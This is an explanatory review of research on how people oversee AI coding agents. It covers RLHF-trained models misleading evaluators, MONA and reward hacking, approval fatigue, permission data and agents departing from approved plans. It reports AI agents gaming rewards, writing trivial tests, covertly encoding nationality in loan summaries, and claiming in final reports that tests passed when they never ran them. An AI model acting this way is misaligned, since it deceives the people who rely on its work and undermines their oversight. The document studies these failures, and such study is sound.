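*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the first model.

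In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. For the reading task, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

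| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Catch rate before training | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Catch rate after training | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

The catch rates cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the extra approvals. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead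 of approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Later work has cast doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training software had cut the passages off very early (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage text, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

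The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they removed the passage and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passage therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or how they prompted it.

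Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, so it is unknown whether people would still be misled after the repairs. They examined the programming task less closely. The software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect, so the programming result is the stronger of the two.

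Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. This reason is a weak defence of the paper's claim to have used standard training, but it describes many approval gates well. A developer who approves a database command without seeing which database it will change also has to judge the request by how it sounds. If the agent lacks the facts too, training on such approvals can reward only persuasion.

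*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, but misleading language became more common, including empty rhetoric and true but deceptive statements. This finding is about the model's language, so it doesn't show how many more wrong answers people would accept.

### Rewarding each step in advance

An agent that works in several steps can also earn undeserved reward by using an early step to make a later one easier to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

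In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program credits an action with its own reward and with the later rewards it leads to. In MONA, an overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows. For each action, the training program adds this judgement to any immediate reward and adjusts the agent using only that total. In a task with three steps, ordinary training chooses the first action to maximise r₁ + r₂ + r₃, where each r is the reward for one step. MONA maximises r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is the overseer's judgement of the first action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see.

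Farquhar and colleagues tested this on an agent that writes tests and then code. In one problem from their dataset, the agent must write a function that takes the three side lengths of a triangle and returns "True" if at least two are equal. The agent first writes ten tests, each with three lengths and the expected answer. Another AI model scores the tests for correctness, but not for whether they cover different cases. The agent then writes the function and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the function passes.

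If all ten tests use triangles with two equal sides, every right answer is "True", and a function that always returns "True" passes them all. A mixed set of tests requires real code. Suppose the agent's code would pass 70% of a mixed set. The score for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the score for the code, so the rewards are as follows, leaving out small adjustments for format and length:

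| | Ten "True" tests | Mixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the code | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the useless tests, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. The experiment's results matched this prediction. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but overly simple tests, followed by poor code. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores, so the MONA agent's better performance on the thorough tests wasn't due to a more watchful overseer.

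The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in real products. The overseer was an AI model, and the task had only two steps. The researchers also told the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that it had little room to improve.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. The agent could still write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. A design submitted for approval is a single step too, so MONA would reward a polished page that hides a fault, as ordinary training would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well.

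### What the agent can no longer learn

In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have given that move a low score in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Similarly, a coding agent might discover from experience that an unusual database layout prevents failed payments, but it would get no reward for proposing the layout to an overseer who saw no point in it.

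The agent can still produce better work than the overseer, because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. But Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's loss of performance was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. They intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably check.

The method also depends on how well the overseer can predict what will work. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' scores for research proposals barely predicted the scores of the finished projects, so an agent trained on such forecasts would learn little about which ideas work. Scoring each step by what it leads to could help, but it can also bring back the problem that MONA removes.

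Farquhar and colleagues showed this with an agent that summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. They designed the data so that using nationality improved the decisions. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which let it use nationality without naming it. MONA prevented this. But when the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the agent again hid nationality in its summaries.

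*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested an imperfect overseer in another of MONA's test environments, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when a box goes in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, agents given ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of games, while agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad play. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the short training may explain the poor performance more than the overseer does.

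### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues propose that approval fatigue and training could reinforce each other. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts any fluent explanation. The company treats the approval as a success and trains on it. The agent then produces more confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the reviewer's scrutiny further. They describe this as a potential feedback loop and report no experiment of their own. The evidence for its links varies:

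| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject less as requests accumulate | Measured for permission prompts, though the early and late figures came from different people |
| Companies train agents on users' reactions | Documented at Cursor |
| Such training can raise the reward without improving the work | Observed in Composer; measured by Wen and colleagues with a stand-in for human approval |
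| Tired approvals lead agents to write easily skimmed plans | Conjecture |
| Those plans make reviewers less careful | Conjecture |

The loop would probably be slow at most companies. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, developers still mostly extract user feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. Mitchell and colleagues also point to a shift towards feedback from AI models. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also mean fewer approvals from tired reviewers reach the training data.

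A reviewer who approves everything wouldn't drive the loop either, because every plan would earn the same reward and training wouldn't favour one style over another. The danger comes from a reviewer who rejects some plans for superficial reasons such as length. People seem to have such preferences. Participants in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, for example, preferred brief plans.

It's less certain that training would make plans easier to skim. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training that rewarded code for passing a weak check made the code harder to read. An agent might win a tired reviewer's approval with a short, confident page, or with one so dense that the reviewer gives up. Short pages could still do harm by leaving things out, as incomplete explanations did to the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

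One experiment could test both conjectures. Researchers would train one copy of an agent on decisions that reviewers made while rested, and another on decisions the same people made late in a long session. They would then plant the same faults in both agents' plans and compare how many a new group of reviewers caught in each.

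## How developers approve in practice: product data and interviews

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. In March, it had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

The fall could have happened without people becoming less careful. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different users, since people who disliked prompts could move to auto mode once it became available. Anthropic doesn't say what period either figure covers or how it was measured.

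None of these figures is a catch rate, because they don't show which proposals were bad. If 20% of plans are bad, a reviewer who rejects 39% of plans could be catching every bad one and rejecting about a quarter of the good ones, or catching no bad ones and rejecting about half of the good ones.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic attributes the high rejection rate to people examining plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan usually arrives once, before the work starts, while prompts interrupt the work dozens of times. But when Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building Waypoint, six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. One read at most a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected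 to inspect the code later. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that people read the plans they accept, though interviews with ten people from the researchers' own networks can't establish how common these habits are.

A plan also gives the reviewer more to object to. If a developer objects to 3% of an agent's choices, they will object to something in 39% of plans that contain sixteen independent choices. Developers may also care more about the choices in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan covers many things that people want to decide, whereas most prompts concern details they have already left to the agent. Felder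 and colleagues' interviewees tended to skip planning for small changes, so the plans in Anthropic's data probably come from harder tasks.

Finally, people may reject a plan simply to revise it. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, 16 developers used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex until they had a plan they were willing to accept. They asked for a revision 21 times. If each request counts as a rejection, they rejected 57% of the plans they ruled on, yet every session ended with an approval. Many of their comments weren't about faults, either. The researchers counted 54 separate requests:

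| What the developer asked for | Requests |
|---|---|
| A change to how the plan was presented | 12 |
| Clarification | 11 |
| A change to how the agent ran the session | 8 |
| A correction or addition to what the software should do | 7 |
| A constraint on how to build it | 7 |
| Tests or other evidence | 6 |
| More detail | 3 |

Revision could therefore explain the whole gap between plans and prompts, even if people read both with equal care. The developers in the experiment may have revised more than usual because the plan was their only task. Anthropic could help settle this by reporting how often users approve the next version of a plan they rejected. If they nearly always approve it, most rejections are requests for edits.

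People also see more prompts than plans, which the two rates don't reflect. At these rates, a developer who received one plan and fifty prompts during a job would reject an average of 0.4 plans and 1.5 prompts.

### Working without prompts

An approval rate covers only the prompts that developers still receive, and many have set up rules to receive fewer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers almost the same thing. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If a developer at the web shop wrote a Python rule to stop prompts about running tests, the rule would also allow a Python script that alters the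 live customer table.

Other developers turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Developers let agents run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

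The rise in interruptions is some evidence of monitoring, but part of it would happen anyway. Users who have turned off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start, since those who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it by then.

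Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Interruptions also come after the agent has started work, so they can stop it from building the wrong feature but can't restore database rows it has already deleted.

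An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. The stable rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, which compares newer users with experienced ones. However, Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, while *SWE-chat* found that it asks less often, in only about 3% of turns.

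People in these logs rejected much of the agent's work, but usually after it was done. They responded to about 46% of the agent's turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed, according to an AI model that labelled the messages. When they saved their changes to the project, they left out about 30% of the code the agent had written. A developer who approves nearly every prompt may therefore still be demanding about the result.

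### The change of default

Anthropic responded to these habits by making auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026 for users who hadn't chosen another setting. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise plan administrators will get an email before their default changes.

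The change is based partly on the experiment in which testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database.

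This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. People choose their mode, and those who approve actions manually may work on riskier systems, for which Anthropic recommends manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful falls even if auto mode is no safer. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under an allow-rule, so nobody was asked to approve them.

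How much a user gains from auto mode depends on how they handled approvals before. In March, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The new default applies automatically to people who had never changed the setting, including any who approve carefully. People who had chosen to start without checks may only be asked once whether they want to switch. Users with broad allow-rules gain some protection, because auto mode sets those rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier.

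### How developers describe their reviewing

Logs record what people clicked but not what they looked at before clicking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The other five described similar experiences.

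The developers began overseeing the agent before it did anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete and limited its independence. They then planned with it, often breaking a job into small pieces to test separately. They rarely watched the agent work and did most of their checking at the end, when they read the changes, ran tests or asked another AI model to look. How carefully they checked depended on the job. One developer, whose colleagues rely on knowing exactly how the code works, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

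Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work. The most important for an approval gate was treating the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what the agent did in between. Reading the plan is easier than reading the code, but it is safe only to the extent that the agent followed the plan.

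Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee good tests, they could treat the code as a black box and never look at it. That condition is hard to meet. The code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes passed every required check. Other developers skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked odd. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function, but it is a poor way to find something the agent left out.

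Finally, developers trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Reading every line is of limited use to someone who can't recognise a fault. Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

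Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary because there is more work than anyone could check completely. Each shortcut may be necessary on its own, but some are dangerous in combination. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code, having already seen the plan. Each of them checked one stage carefully. If a team gives the plan to someone who skims plans and the code to someone who relies on the plan review, both stages will be approved without a careful check.

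The interviews are also old for this field. The developers mostly gave agents small, quick jobs, which may be why they saw little reason to watch them.

### Permission decisions a year later

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests:

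| How they handle requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file they name | 32% |
| Check the command or title | 25% |
| Approve them by default | 21% |

Most respondents said they adjust their attention to the risk. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. If they do this reliably, they could approve 97% of prompts and still catch many of the dangerous ones. But recognising a risky request takes some attention, and a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring." Another described deciding not to read anything because of a deadline three hours away.

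Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against products that use past approvals to learn which requests to allow automatically. A tired person may approve requests inattentively, out of habit or to meet a deadline, and a product that treats those approvals as preferences would keep allowing similar requests.

Refusing a request also achieves less than people may expect. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. If a developer at the web shop refuses a command to delete old orders, the agent can't tell from the refusal alone whether it should use a different command or keep the orders. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let people rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

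Like the product data, these accounts indicate that familiarity reduces checking, but the sources differ on how much developers watch the agent work. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched, while 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and Anthropic's figures show experienced users interrupting more. Task length may explain some of the difference, since there is more to watch when an agent runs for an hour. The questions also differ, and someone who interrupts once a week can truthfully say that they interrupt agents even if they ignore most of what the agents do. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring.

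People's stated limits also fit poorly with their settings. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights. Yet in Anthropic's data, many developers let agents run any Python program without asking, and such a program can usually read every file that the developer can. The survey and the settings data cover different people, so they don't prove that anyone breaks their own limits. But a developer could easily do so without realising it, because the prompt that leads them to grant this permission may be about something as harmless as running tests.

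### Reviews of agent-written code changes

On GitHub, a site where developers share code, someone proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many of these decisions are public. AIDev, a dataset that many researchers use, contains 932,791 pull requests by agents, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

Maintainers reject agents' pull requests far more often than users reject permission prompts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular projects. Maintainers merged 61% and rejected 39%. The rejection rate matches the one for plans only by coincidence, and it doesn't measure the share of flawed proposals that reviewers catch either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that most failed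 because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code didn't build or pass its tests. An automatic check can find a failed build without human attention, and an abandoned pull request may contain good code.

It is hard to tell from these records even whether a person reviewed a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 59% had reviews only from other agents, 10% only from people and 31% from both. By contrast, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found that only 11% of its sample had no comment from a person. The studies used different definitions and selected projects differently, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace.

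*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the figure for human-written ones, about 14%. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human-written changes. That developer knows best what the request meant, but also wants the feature finished. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

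*Habituation at the Gate* suggests that scrutiny weakens over time. Its 400 repeat reviewers approved agents' work in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, while the share of reviews in which they requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates are much lower than for permission prompts because many reviews contain only comments. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which also uses AIDev, found that the link with experience remained after allowing for the date or the size of the change.

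Another possible explanation is that the agents improved, since careful reviewers would then approve more and comment less. *Habituation at the Gate* doesn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that doesn't settle the question, because the wait includes time in the queue and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

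This trend and the one Agarwal and colleagues report could both be real, though they see the two as opposites. More pull requests may get a human review while each reviewer looks less closely. The two studies also cover mostly different months, since the data on repeat reviewers end in July 2025, around when Agarwal and colleagues' measure of unreviewed merges began to fall. Researchers would need to track approved changes and count the faults found later to tell whether reviewers were approving out of habit or justified trust. If reviewers had merely learned to trust better code, the share of approved changes with faults would stay level or fall as their approval rates rose.

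## Records that compare the design with what was built

A reviewer can catch an error only if the material they review contains some sign of it. In one faulty version of the web shop's account-deletion feature, the design specifies erasing the departing customer's invoices, which the accountant must keep, and the code erases them.

In another case, the design is sound. When a customer leaves, the shop should keep their invoices and erase their saved addresses. But the code looks up addresses by address number instead of customer number, so when customer 57 leaves, it erases address 57, which belongs to somebody else. A test with one customer and one address, both numbered 1, would not reveal the mistake.

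In the last version, neither the design nor the code handles login tokens, the stored codes that keep a customer signed in on a phone or browser. As a result, a phone that signed in before the deletion can still use the account.

| | Reading the design | Reading the diff | Comparing the two | Running the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design erases the invoices | Easy to catch for someone who knows the shop | Possible, but the sign is a few lines in 900 | No, because they agree | Yes, if the tester looks for the invoices |
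| Code uses the wrong number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with several customers |
| Both forget the login tokens | Only if the reviewer thinks of them | Only if the reviewer thinks of them | No, because they agree | Yes, if the tester stays signed in on a second device |

Omissions are an old problem. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how small teams of programmers at IBM and elsewhere worked through a design, and later the code, piece by piece. Most of the logic errors they found in one insurance company's program were omissions. Fagan's sample checklist for logic errors has 14 questions about missing items, four about wrong ones and one about unnecessary ones. Inspectors also studied the kinds of error found in recent inspections, so they could look for problems that the design itself did not suggest. The shop's checklist could include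 a question about whether a change should end existing logins.

### What agents do with the plans they state

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with actions in 5,851 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat logs. They used three records of each session where available: the steps the agent stated in advance, the log of its actions, and its final message to the user. They sorted the contents of each record into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands, and defined

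divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps).

Other actions may come between the matched steps, and the count uses the longest sequence that fits. Suppose the shop's agent plans to read the definition of the customer table, write the deletion function, run the tests, write the settings page and run the tests again. The log contains read, read, write, write, run. Four of the five planned steps appear in order, because the agent skipped the first test run, so the divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Only the type of each step counts, so writing the deletion function with the wrong number in it would still match the planned write.

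In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36, and agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Both figures are rough. A typical log had 59 actions and a typical plan only six steps, so a planned step could easily match an unrelated action of the same type, which hides some departures from the plan. But the AI model that extracted steps from the agents' prose sometimes invented them, and these could be wrongly counted as dropped. In a hand check, 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the text.

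These were stated plans that the users had not necessarily approved. Some were task lists that the agent kept as it worked, and others were remarks beginning with "I'll" or "let me". The 27.7% therefore doesn't measure how often agents depart from approved designs.

Divergence also did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Some departures probably improved the work, since an agent that discovers an obstacle should change its plan. Developers also correct only the faults they notice, so uncorrected code may still be wrong.

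*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure of success and analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it with a test, repair it and check the repair. For two of the four models, successful runs followed these steps significantly more closely than failed ones, but for the other two there was no reliable difference. Reminding agents of the plan every five steps improved their results, while a plan missing an important step could produce worse results than no plan. Some agents also failed with a plan on problems they solved without one, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then struggle to satisfy it.

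### Whether agents keep to an approved plan

Felder and colleagues collected more direct evidence by having agents build 32 approved plans for the bookmark manager without further human help. Each of the 16 participants had accepted two of the plans. The researchers then traced 51 requests that participants had added during review, such as a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks.

The agents fulfilled 42 of the 51. They fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint, the researchers' planning tool, and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary modes concerned tests, final checks or building in stages. One developer had asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement. The agent included this step in the plan but never carried it out.

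Every build passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, even one that left out the planned web and mobile screens. Another 16 builds, which the agents made without any plan, also passed. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the tests whether an agent had kept to what the developer approved, and had to compare the plan with the code and the log.

The gap between the two tools is harder to interpret because participants made different requests in each, and a request for a new button may be easier to fulfil than one for a final check. Waypoint also required the agent to record evidence for each criterion while building, so the better result may have had little to do with how people reviewed the plan.

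### What the final report leaves out

Few developers will trace every request through the code. Some treat the plan as a record of what was built, as the interviews in the previous section showed, and others rely on the agent's final message.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these messages referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure overstates the problem, because a typical message made four claims and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even if all four claims are true, they can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Few users want a list of every file the agent opened.

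Claims with no supporting action are a bigger concern. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command to do so. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. All 99 came from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share among all claims is probably lower.

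As the work departed further from the plan, the reports also tended to match the plan more closely relative to the log. The researchers measured this by calculating how much of each report matched the plan, in order, and subtracting how much matched the log. The correlation between this difference and the work's divergence from the plan was 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when agents had followed their plans, and the plan better when divergence was highest.

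Some of the drift may come from the method, which sorted plan steps and claims by their wording but actions by the tool and command the agent used. If an agent planned to "verify" the invoices and reported that it had "verified" them, the plan and the report would match even if the log listed that check under another type. If the drift is real, a developer who reads only the final message is less likely to learn of large departures from the plan than of small ones.

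### Whether early errors are cheaper to fix

A reviewer can catch the invoice error in the design or in the diff, so the argument for catching it early depends on whether an early fix costs less. Fagan wrote that correcting errors in the early stages of a project was 10 to 100 times cheaper than in its last half. In 1981, the software engineer Barry Boehm published a well-known curve showing the same pattern. In one summary, a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing.

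The evidence for the curve is thinner than its fame suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. The book used data from four companies, which never published the individual data points. One of the four sources was Fagan's work at IBM, so Fagan and Boehm don't provide independent support. A later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples.

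Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and the errors they fixed. The median times to find and fix an error, in minutes, were:

| Where the team removed the error | Requirements errors | Design errors |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | – |
| Design inspection | 9 | 8 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 9 |
| Unit testing | 10 | 11 |
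| Integration testing | 33 | 17 |
| System testing | 24 | 13 |

None of the differences within either column was statistically reliable, and no increase in the data was close to fiftyfold. The only reliable increase was for errors made during planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review.

This is good evidence against a general law, but it doesn't prove that late errors are quick to fix. The data stop before delivery, so they exclude the errors that customers found. Most projects were small, with a median team size of six people and a median length of two months. All of them used the same management process, which includes frequent reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Some errors also took much longer than the median. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes each to fix in a requirements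 review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

Menzies and colleagues suggested that modern tools might have flattened the curve by making large changes easier. AI agents make such changes much easier still. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, an agent working from an ordinary plan built a whole feature in 15 minutes on average, at a cost of $3.29. Discarding and rebuilding the feature would cost less than an hour of a developer's time.

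Reading the new version still takes a person's time. The insurance company's teams inspected about 540 lines of code an hour, so a 900-line diff would take them about 100 minutes. Suppose a developer at the web shop spends eight minutes reviewing a design, about the average for ordinary plan mode, and catches half of the serious design errors. If each error caught early saves 100 minutes of rereading, the review saves time overall when more than 16% of designs contain one (8 ÷ (0.5 × 100)). If the developer can reread just the changed lines in 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 80%, and it makes more sense to let the agent build first.

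But if the error would otherwise reach the live shop, erase real invoices and take 1,000 minutes to fix, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Quick rewriting weakens the old argument only for errors that someone will find while the work is still easy to discard.

### Where to put the review

Developers disagree about whether to focus their attention on the plan or the resulting code. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues had once worked without plans and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Another warned that even a very tight plan "does not mean the output will match your expectations."

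A plan is quick to read and change, but it is only a forecast, like the research proposals whose ratings barely predicted how the finished projects turned out. Finished work can be tested, but it takes longer to read, and rejecting it discards more work.

Fagan's teams inspected designs much more detailed than a one-page plan, though their results are sometimes given as a reason to favour the plan. One design statement corresponded to three to ten instructions in the code. At that level of detail, a 900-line change would need 90 to 300 statements, more than a one-page plan can hold. The teams also inspected the code afterwards. In the insurance company's program, the two inspections together found 82% of the errors known after six months' use, so the figure can't be credited to design review alone.

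*Reviewing Claude Code's work*, a user guide, recommends reviewing the plan when a job is slow or expensive to repeat, such as training a model, and reviewing the result when the job is quick and inexpensive to repeat, such as editing a website. It advises doing both when the task is unfamiliar or the possible damage is unclear. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which describes a workflow with AI reviewers, requires both reviews whenever there is a plan and forbids merging them.

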